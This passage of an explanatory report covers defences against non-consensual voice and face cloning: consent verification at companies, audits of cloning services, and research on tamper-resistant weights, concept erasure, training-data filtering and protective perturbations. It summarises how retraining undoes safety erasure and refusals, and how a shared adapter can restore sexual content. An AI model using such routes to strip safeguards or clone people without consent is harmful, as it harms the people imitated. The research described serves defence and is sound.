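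Companies also still sell voice fine-tuning. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* describes an instant service, which uses reference conditioning, and Professional Voice Cloning, which fine-tunes the model on about 30 minutes of recordings. Microsoft sells a similar product called professional voice. OpenAI copies voices from a sample of at most 60 seconds, but only for eligible customers, who must contact its sales team.

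### Who is ordering

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning services. Four of them (Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript) asked new customers only for a name, an email address or both, according to Brookman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025). Consumer Reports recommends that services also collect credit card details so that they can trace fraudulent audio to a user.

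ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* says that everyone who uses its cloning tools must provide contact and payment information, which helps the company block accounts linked to fraud. Microsoft goes further for professional voice by having customers describe their intended use in an application form.

These checks identify the customer, who may not be the person in the recordings. A former partner who pays with their own card would pass most of them. The customer's details could later help a victim or the police find out who ordered the model, and the risk of being identified may deter some people.

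### Why harmless files pass a filter

A content filter checks for material that is harmful in itself, such as nudity, threats or instructions for violence. Twenty holiday photographs or a folder of emails about meetings and dinner plans contain none of this. Training on them is wrongful when the person has not consented, and neither the files nor the finished adapter shows whether they have. Research has also found dataset screening incomplete even for material that is harmful in itself.

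Black Forest Labs' *Developer Terms of Service* (2025) state that the company has no duty to screen what customers submit in advance, and that doing so "may be impossible". Its API terms instead require developers who build on FLUX to screen the material that goes through their own applications. An image may therefore pass through two companies, with Black Forest Labs relying partly on the developer, which is closer to the user, to screen it.

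A company can still look for indirect signs. One is a single face that dominates the set. Face-recognition software can group the faces by similarity and calculate

s = m / n

where n is the number of photographs and m is the number that contain the most frequent face. If the same woman appears in 18 of 20 photographs, s is 0.9. A set of livestock pictures scores 0, and a family album usually falls in between. The score is cheap to compute and shows fairly reliably whether a customer is training a model of one person. However, a woman who wants portraits of herself gets the same score as someone who is stalking her.

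The sign is even less informative for voices, since nearly every cloning order contains only one speaker. For text, it can point to the wrong person, since other people may have written most of a correspondence archive, as they had in the one Wellyanto and colleagues used.

Companies can also compare the data with a list of public figures. ElevenLabs blocks the voices of hundreds of politicians, candidates and celebrities, which it calls No-Go Voices. Such a list can stop someone from imitating a president before an election, when a single fake recording might reach thousands of voters. But Wagner and Cetinic identified 16,078 people among Civitai's face adapters, far more than the hundreds ElevenLabs blocks, and a list of famous people doesn't protect a classmate or a colleague.

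Adding everyone to the list would not work well even if everyone were willing. Suppose f is the chance that the software wrongly matches an upload with any one person on the list. With N people on the list, the expected number of false matches per upload is

N × f

If f is one in a million, a list of 1,000 people produces a false match in about one upload in 1,000. A list of 100 million people produces about 100 false matches for every upload, and the company could not tell which match, if any, was right.

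### Asking the person

A consent check doesn't need the list because it asks the person to take part. ElevenLabs' *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice* describes a version in which the customer uploads recordings and then has ten seconds to read a displayed text aloud. Software then compares the voice in the reading with the one in the recordings. In the simplest such test, the job goes ahead if the cosine similarity of the two voices' speaker vectors reaches a threshold the company chooses. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine speakers who have a cold or use a different microphone. ElevenLabs gives customers five attempts before they have to ask its staff to verify the voice manually.

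The software compares only the two sets of recordings the customer supplied, so the check protects a private person as well as a celebrity. Other companies use variants of this check. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* requires a recorded statement before fine-tuning, and Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes a similar step for developers who use its service.

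| Service | What the speaker reads aloud | What the company compares |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Professional Voice Cloning | A displayed text, within ten seconds | The voice with the uploaded recordings |
| Microsoft, professional voice | A set statement with the speaker's and the customer's names | The voice with the training recordings |
| OpenAI, custom voices | A fixed sentence | The wording, and the voice with the sample |
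| Speechify, service for developers | A phrase issued for that request | The wording, and the voice with the sample |

A new phrase for each request has an advantage over a fixed sentence, because an earlier recording will not contain it. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes having a language model write a new consent sentence for each session.

The wording also determines what the person has agreed to. In OpenAI's sentence, the speaker gives consent to OpenAI without naming the customer who will use the voice. Microsoft's statement names the customer's company, but the speaker says only that they are "aware" of the plan to create and use a synthetic version of their voice. Neither limits what the voice may later say. An actor who expects to narrate a cookery course could find her voice in a political advertisement, and only a separate contract would help her.

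ElevenLabs is stricter and lets customers make a Professional Voice Clone only of their own voice, even if another person consents, according to its *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* The other person has to make the clone on their own account and can then share it. This means the company doesn't have to judge contracts, and the speaker decides whom to share the voice with. The rule is awkward for patients who can no longer speak, because their families may have old recordings but cannot produce a live reading.

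ElevenLabs acknowledges that verification shows only that the customer was present and took part, and cannot guarantee whose recording it is. No voice check can show that the speaker was free to refuse. Someone with a controlling partner might read the sentence because refusing would be dangerous.

Image services could use the same method with a live selfie instead of the reading, but their published rules rely mainly on the customer's word. Under Black Forest Labs' developer terms, anyone who uploads a person's likeness promises to have the necessary permission. The company's *Usage Policy* (2026) requires "verified, documented, and informed consent" for realistic depictions that are sexual, degrading, misleading or otherwise abusive, but gives no procedure for verifying it. fal's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits sexual depictions of a person without consent. Replicate's *Acceptable Use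 Policy* bans harassment and tells customers to respect other people's rights in the data they upload, but doesn't mention likeness or consent. These rules give a company grounds to close an account, but they won't stop a customer who is willing to lie.

Text is even harder to check, because one typed sentence contains too little style to match against a folder of emails. A company could send a consent request to the address the person wrote the emails from, which would at least require a reply from someone who controls that account. This would not help with old letters, or with chat messages in a service the company cannot contact.

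### The Consumer Reports test and a later audit

The Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with four of the six services: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four had no technical means of checking consent and only asked customers to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required someone to speak a particular phrase first. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that their safeguards were better but not foolproof.

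Consumer Reports picked free or cheap services with a range of practices, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole market. It does show that popular companies were selling voice cloning without a check competitors had already built. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports calls on companies to add a technical consent check and argues that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law.

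Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated sixteen months later, on 27 July, alleges that Speechify, one of the four, still let customers sign up with only an email address. Law students at UCLA prepared it. According to the complaint, Speechify's consumer products relied on a ticked box and a script-reading step that did not establish consent. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. The complaint is one side's case against one company, and no court or regulator has endorsed it.

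Speechify changed its rules for software developers soon afterwards. Since 23 September 2026, developers who use its service to clone a voice have had to submit a recording of the speaker reading a newly issued phrase. Before that, they had to send only the speaker's name and email address. Speechify gave less than its usual twelve months' notice because it considered cloning without such a check "a safety liability". The new rule covers the programming interface, which is separate from the Studio product in the complaint, and does not remove voices already cloned.

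It is less clear whether ElevenLabs currently verifies the speaker in its instant service. Its technical documentation says that both the instant and the professional service do so, but ElevenLabs' *Safety* mentions verification only for the professional one. This matters because a fraudster with a short clip would choose the instant service.

### What a flag is worth

Even if a company had a good detector of non-consensual jobs, most of the jobs it flagged would be legitimate. Suppose a company receives 100,000 training jobs and 1,000 of them lack the targeted person's consent. A detector based on signs such as those above catches 90 percent of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 99,000. It flags 900 non-consensual jobs and 4,950 legitimate ones, so only about 15 percent of its 5,850 flags are correct.

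The reason is that jobs with consent are so much more common. The odds that a flagged job lacks consent are the odds before the flag, multiplied by how much likelier a flag is for a job without consent:

(1,000 / 99,000) × (0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 0.18

The detector makes two correct flags for every eleven wrong ones. If 10,000 of the jobs lacked consent, 67 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct, and if only 100 did, less than 2 percent would be. A company therefore cannot judge a detector by its error rates alone.

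Refusing every flagged job would turn away 4,950 customers who had done nothing wrong. Human review would not help much, because reviewers would have the same holiday photographs as the software and no more evidence of consent. At ten minutes per job, it would also take 975 hours.

Proof of consent adds information that the files lack. Suppose the company asks for it whenever the detector raises a flag. Of the customers who have consent, 90 percent manage to prove it, and 5 percent of those who lack consent get through anyway. The company then refuses 495 jobs with consent and 855 without. The odds that a refusal is right rise to

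0.18 × (0.95 / 0.10) ≈ 1.7

or 63 percent.

The company could also drop the detector and ask for proof of consent in every job that concerns one real person. Suppose the company can recognise these jobs without error, and there are 20,000 of them, including all 1,000 that lack consent.

| Policy | Refused, without consent | Refused, with consent | Refusals that are right | Jobs that need proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
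| Refuse every flagged job | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 0 |
| Ask for proof after a flag | 855 | 495 | 63% | 5,850 |
| Ask for proof in every job about one person | 950 | 1,900 | 33% | 20,000 |

Asking for the person's consent in every job whose data concern one person stops the most non-consensual training, because it also covers the 100 jobs that the detector misses. It turns away 1,405 more legitimate customers than asking only when the detector flags a job, though some of them would succeed on a second attempt. Software can tell fairly well whether the data concern one person, and that person then answers whether they consent. Voice services that check every order already work this way.

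All these numbers are invented, and the second row is correct only if the two checks fail independently. A customer who knows how to avoid a flag may also be good at producing false proof, so the gain from combining the checks could be smaller.

### The privacy cost of matching

To check consent by comparing two voices, a company has to compute a biometric description of each, which is the kind of data the check is supposed to protect. If the order is illegitimate, the voice in the uploaded recordings belongs to someone who has not agreed to any of this and may not know the company exists.

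Comparing two samples is less intrusive than searching a list, because the company needs no permanent database of people and could delete both descriptions afterward. But companies want evidence in case of a dispute. According to *Limited Access*, Microsoft reserves the right to run biometric speaker recognition on the consent statement, and keeps both the statement and the finished voice model. Speechify keeps the recording as the voice's consent record. OpenAI does not offer voice creation to customers under its Zero Data Retention arrangement.

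Storing consent recordings also creates a risk. Three seconds of audio can be enough to clone a voice, and a spoken consent statement usually lasts longer than that. If an archive of these statements leaked, criminals would have clear samples of many voices, some with the speakers' names attached. A leaked archive of verification selfies would create a similar risk for images.

A company could keep a signed record that the comparison succeeded and delete the recordings after a fixed period, but it would then have less evidence if the speaker later denied having agreed. A short period seems reasonable for an ordinary customer who clones their own voice, while an actor who licenses hers to a studio may want the company to keep the recordings until the contract ends.

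Black Forest Labs' API terms allow the company to use customers' inputs, including photographs, to train and improve its own models. Someone who agreed to let a friend make one set of portraits may not have expected this.

### After the training run

Companies can also test a finished model before releasing it to the customer. A March 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum describes a fine-tuning job that failed during a step called "moderation eval refusals_v3". The name suggests that OpenAI tests whether a newly trained model still refuses harmful requests. A model trained on a colleague's emails could easily pass such a test, because it can write just like the colleague and still refuse to help with a weapon.

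A test for likeness would not be enough either, because a close resemblance shows only that the training worked. An image service could test whether a model of a real person also produces nudity, but it might have to generate the images it wants to prevent.

Monitoring is more promising as long as the model stays on the company's computers, because every request then passes through them. ElevenLabs says that it uses automated classifiers, human reviewers and internal investigations, and takes reports from the public. Replicate reserves the right to carry out automated and manual reviews. If a service lets customers download the finished adapter, however, it can't monitor what they do with the downloaded copy.

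Consumer Reports recommends that voice services block phrases common in scams, watermark their audio and provide a tool that recognises it. Testers from the Consumer Federation of America found no such block at Speechify. Its voices read out a demand for a parcel fee, a boss's request for gift cards and a grandchild's plea for bail money. The testers also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to read the message from the 2024 New Hampshire call.

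A phrase filter might have stopped these well-known scripts, but it would also block a radio play or a course on recognising fraud. It would miss an imitation that uses harmless words, such as a short message in a daughter's voice that asks her father to ring a new number. The company would need to know who will hear the message, which it usually doesn't.

Companies generally close accounts after the damage is done. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that ElevenLabs banned the user behind the Biden recording in January 2024, after the calls had gone out. The company's classifier rated a cleaned-up copy of the recording an 84 percent match with ElevenLabs' technology. At the time, five of its 40 staff handled content.

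Closing an account can cut off access to a model that exists only on the company's servers, whereas copies already downloaded from a hosting site remain usable after the site removes the file. The customer still keeps any audio or pictures they have saved. To stop a banned customer from returning, the company has to recognise them when they next sign up, which is difficult if it asked only for an email address. The customer may also be able to train the next model on their own computer.

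## Open weights built to resist retraining

When someone trains a model at home, no company can refuse the job. The developer of the base model can still affect what that training achieves, but only before releasing the weights. A tamper-resistant safeguard is a way of preparing the weights so that a particular ability stays absent even after someone tries to train it back in. Most research on these safeguards concerns language models and dangerous scientific knowledge, and only a small part concerns pictures of people.

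### What the developer is trying to achieve

Let θ stand for the released weights. A fine-tuning run a changes them to a(θ) and has a cost, such as a number of training steps or hours of computing. H scores a model on the unwanted task, U scores it on everything else, and B is the largest budget the safeguard should withstand. The developer wants to find

max_θ [ U(θ) − λ H(a*(θ)) ]

where a* = argmax_{a: cost(a) ≤ B} H(a(θ))

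The second line is the inner level, which describes the person who retrains the model. This person takes the weights as given and picks, from all the runs that fit the budget, the one that restores the most unwanted ability. The first line is the outer level, which describes the developer. The developer looks for weights that still do badly at the unwanted task after that run but do well at everything else. λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up.

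The definition has to include a budget because someone with enough computing power could train an unprotected model from scratch. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues therefore exclude anyone who could spend a significant fraction of the original training cost. They also point out that a developer could resist every attack by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless, so the definition needs U as well. For open weights, U should also count lawful fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people download them.

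### Simulating the attack during training

Nobody can solve the inner level exactly. It would mean trying every possible dataset and training method, and starting again after each change to θ. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, simulates a sample of short fine-tuning runs instead and minimises

λ_TR · E_{a∼A}[ L_TR(a(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here A is the set of simulated runs and E is the average over them. L_TR is low when the retrained model still fails at the unwanted task. L_retain is low when the model still predicts harmless text well and processes it much as it did before.

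For L_TR, TAR rewards weights that keep the model's predictions uncertain, as measured by their entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is highest when every possible next word is equally likely. With this loss, simulated attacks eventually made little progress at any point in the run. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried the more obvious choice, rewarding weights that make the attacker's training loss high, but that loss rose sharply for the first few steps of a simulated attack and then quickly fell.

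The researchers applied TAR to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, then tried up to 26 attacks on it, which ran for 500 training steps by default. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge, where random guessing scores 25 percent.

| Subject | Score without a defence | Score with TAR, after retraining | General accuracy without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
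| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

RMU, an earlier method, also looked effective on biosecurity before retraining, but its score rose from 31.2 percent to 64.9 percent afterwards. Counting only accuracy above guessing, TAR blocked 78 percent of the undefended model's biosecurity knowledge after retraining, while RMU blocked 12 percent. By the same measure, the biosecurity model lost 30 percent of its general knowledge under TAR.

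TAR was less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting harmful knowledge. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. TAR's resistance to adapter-style training, which most makers of face models use, also varied. The weakness arises because TAR's objective averages over the retraining runs the developer thought to simulate, instead of using the worst run an attacker could carry out within budget.

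### Immunising an image model

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, applied a similar idea to image generators. They call it immunisation. If c is the concept to block and φ stands for the numbers that fine-tuning adjusts, such as an adapter, the developer solves

max_θ L(x_I, c; θ, φ*), where φ* = argmin_φ L(x_A, c; θ, φ)

L is the usual denoising loss, and x_A and x_I are separate samples of images of the concept. The inner level trains the adapter to draw the concept as well as it can. The outer level then changes the base model's weights so that even this adapter draws it badly. To save computing time, Zheng and Yeh take only one inner training step each time they adjust the base model, so their simulated attacker is much weaker than a real one.

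The first test used models from which an object, such as a parachute or a French horn, had already been erased. A classifier recognised the object in 1.3 percent of these models' pictures. After a short round of adapter training on 20 pictures, the share rose to 45.5 percent without immunisation and 2.2 percent with it. But immunisation also lowered recognition of the nine other objects in the test from 70.6 to 49.3 percent, a large side effect of blocking one object.

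A second experiment is closer to the problem of faces. Zheng and Yeh immunised a model against ten specific objects, including a particular chair and a particular purse, and then fine-tuned it on four to six photographs of each. By one measure, immunisation reduced likeness by 37 percent for Textual Inversion, 28 percent for adapters and 12 percent for full DreamBooth training. With DreamBooth, the immunised model reproduced the chair and a lighthouse more closely than the ordinary model did. The experiment included no faces, and the method needs pictures of the target before the model is released.

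### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure is an older and simpler approach. The developer takes a finished model and trains it to stop responding to a word. In a common version, the training target is

ε* = ε_0(z, ∅) − λ [ ε_0(z, c) − ε_0(z, ∅) ]

where ε_0 is the original model's estimate of the noise in a noisy picture z, ∅ is an empty caption and c is the unwanted concept. The bracket contains the difference that the caption makes. The erased model learns to move in the opposite direction, so asking for the concept leads away from it.

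Unlike TAR and IMMA, basic erasure does not train the model against a simulated attacker, and later training can undo it by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to erase 100 celebrities from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on photographs of other celebrities and measured how often recognition software found the erased people in the output. In a separate test, they erased the concepts of self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

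| Erasure method | Erased celebrities, before and after fine-tuning | Unsafe pictures, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6%, 96.5% | Not tested |
| ESD | 14.4%, 95.0% | 54.7%, 84.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3%, 93.9% | 84.0%, 87.2% |
| SHS | 7.5%, 89.3% | 40.3%, 84.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0%, 69.3% | 31.7%, 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2%, 39.1% | 27.5%, 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1%, 0.4% | 64.9%, 67.0% |

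Five of the methods lost most of their effect on celebrities, even though the new photographs showed none of the erased people. Suriyakumar and colleagues proved in a simplified mathematical model that some of the erased material must return whenever the new training pushes the weights even partly in the same direction. UCE was the exception for celebrities, but it had removed much less of the unsafe material. Its stability is also little evidence of how it would hold up against someone who has photographs of the erased person, because the experiment deliberately excluded such photographs.

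Researchers have more recently tried to make erasure last. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) noticed that fine-tuning changes some of a model's attention heads much less than others. Attention heads are small parts of the network, and the ones here relate words in the caption to areas of the picture. The researchers argue that if erasure alters the stable heads, later training tends to pull those heads back towards their original behaviour. Their method, SHACE, therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and makes the erasure elsewhere.

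Researchers used SHACE and an older method, ESD, to erase guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained each resulting model on four pictures of a dog. The failure rate, which measures how often the erased concept still appears, rose from 0 to 6 percent for SHACE and from 2 to 24 percent for ESD. With adversarial prompts, it rose from 10 to 16 percent for SHACE and from 20 to 51 percent for ESD.

A control experiment makes the explanation less certain. After fine-tuning, the basic failure rate was 34 percent with no protected heads and 4 percent with 30 randomly chosen heads protected, slightly better than SHACE. The choice of heads mattered only on the adversarial test, where the random selection failed 42 percent of the time. Li and colleagues say that no existing method of this kind offers a general guarantee once someone trains directly on the erased concept.

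### Leaving the material out from the start

A developer can also leave the unwanted material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on filtered data. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In another, they used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the total computing.

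The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text related to such threats, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. The filtered models still did much worse on that subject than the unfiltered one. By comparison, they report that others could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

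Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles also did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous material. This is probably because most safeguards added to a finished model suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

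A filtered model can still read and use documents supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped by making the models bad at answering from such documents, but no combination of defences resisted someone who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps a high barrier. Someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the real obstacle. The dataset they used for their attacks contains 24,453 documents, and its creators reported spending more than $200,000 on it and the related tests.

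Removing data had only a modest effect on a much larger model. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that comes close to the best closed models on coding tests. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, so the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

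This was a weaker intervention than O'Brien and colleagues' filter. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot could not change what K3 had learned in its original training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed security material from two later training stages but kept general coding tasks. A model that can find and repair a flaw already has much of the skill needed to exploit it. Constantin reports no test of how much retraining would recover the missing 9.5 points.

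### Tests by people other than the inventors

Every measurement of resistance is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own. If researchers try a set of attacks T from the larger set A_B of all attacks within the budget, then

max_{a∈T} H(a(θ)) ≤ max_{a∈A_B} H(a(θ))

A safeguard can look strong only because its inventors missed an effective attack, and independent tests have often been less favourable than the inventors' own. TAR's inventors tried more attacks than was usual at the time, but O'Brien and colleagues cite two later evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because of these problems and the resources needed to run it.

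*TamperBench* (2026), a common set of tests for language models, cites earlier research in which the inventors of defences reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers found that the best methods resisted only several hundred. The benchmark tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It finds that current defences largely fail when developers add them while training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Neither releasing a model before that stage nor releasing it afterwards appears consistently more resistant, since the difference runs in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy study of open-weight models, calls safeguards built into the weights promising but early-stage and technically demanding.

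Researchers have also recently tested image models for side effects. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) applies 16 methods for erasing nudity to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checks whether the model can still compose ordinary scenes. ResAlign, a method designed to survive later fine-tuning, comes in two versions. Results for the safety-first version ranged from a 5.9 percent gain on one measure to a 13.1 percent loss on another. Results for the usefulness-first version ranged from an 11 percent gain to an 11.4 percent loss. These losses are smaller than the one Zheng and Yeh found, though the tests measure different abilities.

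### Why a face is different from a dangerous fact

Filtering training data works best when the missing knowledge is hard to obtain. A dataset that cost more than $200,000 might deter someone who wants to retrain a model on biological threats, but someone targeting a real person can get twenty pictures from a public profile for free.

Since the base model does not know most private people in the first place, the developer would have to block the ability to learn new faces. This creates a conflict in the objective itself. Let S(θ) be the average likeness that a model with weights θ reaches after training on one person's photographs, and suppose that a share q of all such training has the person's consent. If the developer counts likeness as a benefit in those cases and as a harm, weighted by λ, in the others, the total is

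q S(θ) − λ (1 − q) S(θ) = [ q − λ (1 − q) ] S(θ)

S(θ) appears in both terms because the weights contain no information about consent, so no choice of weights can allow training with consent and block training without it. If the bracket is positive, the developer should make faces as easy to learn as possible, and if it is negative, as hard as possible. If 95 percent of the training had consent, for example, blocking faces would make sense only if the developer judged that one harmful model did more harm than 19 lawful models did good. Nobody knows the real share. With biological threats, by contrast, a developer can remove a narrow subject and keep most of what lawful users want.

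Immunisation avoids this conflict by blocking fine-tuning only on selected people. The developer would need photographs of each person before release. Zheng and Yeh tested their method mainly on one concept at a time, whereas Civitai's adapters depicted about 16,000 people. Even if immunisation worked for that many faces at once, anyone added to the list later would be unprotected until the next model, and the earlier version would stay in circulation.

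Blocking some faces could also make others harder to learn. In the experiment by Suriyakumar and colleagues, training a model on one group of celebrities restored its ability to depict another, which suggests that a model uses many of the same weights for different faces. A change strong enough to block one woman's face might also affect women who look like her, though nobody seems to have measured this.

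Erasing a celebrity's name from a model can still stop people who would only type the name into a prompt and not modify the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models. But someone who trains an adapter on the celebrity's photographs doesn't need the model to recognize the name, because they supply both the face and a new word for it.

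Resistance to retraining also does not prevent reference conditioning, in which a model takes a person's likeness from a photograph or recording supplied as input. A face encoder can use a photograph much as a language model trained on filtered data can use a textbook in its prompt. Many voice models need only a short clip to clone a voice, so making them hard to fine-tune would prevent little cloning.

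### Removing sexual imagery instead

To prevent non-consensual intimate imagery, a developer can remove only the sexual content, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest. This largely avoids the conflict over faces and affects a much narrower range of lawful uses, mainly adult content with consenting or invented subjects, along with some art and medical illustration.

If a base model cannot draw sexual images, training an adapter on someone's holiday photographs will not enable it to. Neither will giving a single photograph to a face encoder or an editing tool. Limiting the base model in this way therefore covers reference conditioning as well as fine-tuning, unlike a rule about person-specific models. It does not prevent non-sexual forgeries, such as a fake picture of a person at a political rally.

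*Unlearn in Context* (2026) found that erasing nudity using a more varied set of prompts removes more of it than using the keyword "nudity" alone. On a standard set of 4,703 test prompts, the broader approach cut the remaining detections of nudity by 44 percent with one erasure method and 52 percent with another, but did not eliminate them. Li and colleagues report consistently low numbers of exposed body parts for SHACE on a set of the same size, before any fine-tuning.

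The main question here is whether erasure survives when someone trains the model on a person. Li and colleagues tested this after erasing guns. The basic failure rate rose from 0 to 4 percent with SHACE and from 4 to 10 percent with ResAlign. This is encouraging, because someone making a face adapter usually trains on clothed photographs and would not be trying to restore nudity. Li and colleagues also report good results for nudity, but their test with a person covered only guns. Training on people might bring back nudity more easily than guns, because a human body is much closer to nudity than to a gun.

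Deliberate retraining is harder to resist. Zheng and Yeh took a model with nudity erased and retrained it on 50 images that contained nudity. Without immunisation, the retrained model produced 60 percent fewer nude details than the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and with immunisation it produced 80 percent fewer. Immunisation thus halved the number of nude details but did not eliminate them, even though the training set was small.

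Leaving sexual images out of the original training data might give longer-lasting protection, as filtering did for biology. However, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts and not for broad tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which a model can show without any special knowledge. Sexual imagery may fall between the two. A model trained on images of swimwear, sculpture and anatomical drawings can probably infer part of what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only text, and they count on data being expensive, whereas sexual images are plentiful and free online.

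### Other adapters and older models

One person can do the retraining for everyone else. Making an adapter that restores sexual content in general requires no photographs of any target, and its maker may intend it only for lawful adult pictures. Once it is public, someone else can use it with an adapter of a particular person. Of the 1,451 sexual models that Cui and colleagues found through a 4chan board, 587 were not adapters of specific people.

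For this reason, a budget set for each attacker can mislead. If restoring sexual content takes 1,000 hours of computing and 10,000 people download the result, that is six minutes of computing per user. A safeguard that would stop almost any individual acting alone could fail soon after release if one well-equipped enthusiast publishes an adapter. Hosting sites would then have to decide what to do about adapters that depict no real person and may break no rule.

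Models that are already public set a further limit. If M is the set of models available for download, the best result someone can get within the budget is

max_{m∈M} max_{a: cost(a) ≤ B} H(a(θ_m))

Adding a well-protected model to M can at best leave this maximum unchanged. For example, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the hacking tasks, so someone who found K3.1 Pro's 81 percent too low could download that model instead. Maier reports that Moonshot defends its release in these relative terms, saying that it does not want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

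This argument is stronger for hacking than for faces. Attackers and defenders both keep improving, so last year's hacking model gradually loses value. People don't get better at recognising forged photographs at the same rate, and Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 can already produce convincing likenesses. If every developer protected its models from now on, the safeguards would affect users who wanted the newest generators or good video, but a stranger who wanted a few still pictures of one person could keep using a model from 2023 or 2024.

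## Altering photographs and recordings so that training on them fails

A developer cannot build a model that learns only the faces of people who agree to it, so some researchers alter the photographs instead. A protective perturbation is a set of small changes that someone makes to a photograph or recording before posting it. People should barely notice the changes, but a model trained on the altered file should do a poor job of learning the person's face or voice. The approach builds on adversarial examples, pictures with tiny, carefully chosen changes that make image-recognition software mislabel them.

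### How software chooses the changes

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, designed such changes to disrupt DreamBooth training on faces. If x_i is one of a person's n photographs and δ_i is the change to it, they look for

δ_i* = argmax_{δ_i} L(θ*, x_i)

where θ* = argmin_θ Σ_{j=1}^{n} L_DB(θ, x_j + δ_j) and ‖δ_i‖_∞ ≤ η

L is the usual denoising loss, and L_DB is the DreamBooth loss with its prior-preservation term. The stranger trains on the altered photographs and gets the weights θ*. The protector wants a model with those weights to make the largest possible errors on the original photographs. η limits how far each colour value can change. In recent tests it is often about 12 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a red value of 140 could become anything from 128 to 152.

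Solving the problem exactly would require a full training run for every candidate change. Le and colleagues approximate the solution with a stand-in model, which they train briefly on unaltered photographs. They then shift the pixels in the direction that raises the model's error, train it on the altered photographs, and repeat. The process took about five minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

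### Protecting against editing, style imitation and voice cloning

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) presents PhotoGuard, which protects a single picture against editing, a process that involves no training. PhotoGuard alters the picture so that the editing model's encoder produces nearly the same numbers for it as for a different image, such as a plain grey one. The edited image then keeps little of the original photograph. A stronger version disrupts the whole generation process, so the result also doesn't follow the user's instruction.

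*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) protects an artist's style by altering artworks so that a model's internal description of each one shifts towards a different style. A model trained on several altered works then learns the wrong style. AntiFake (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) protects a voice. It changes a recording so that cloning systems compute the wrong speaker vector, according to the survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025). Its developers optimised the changes against several models at once to make them more likely to work on others.

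### What the developers reported

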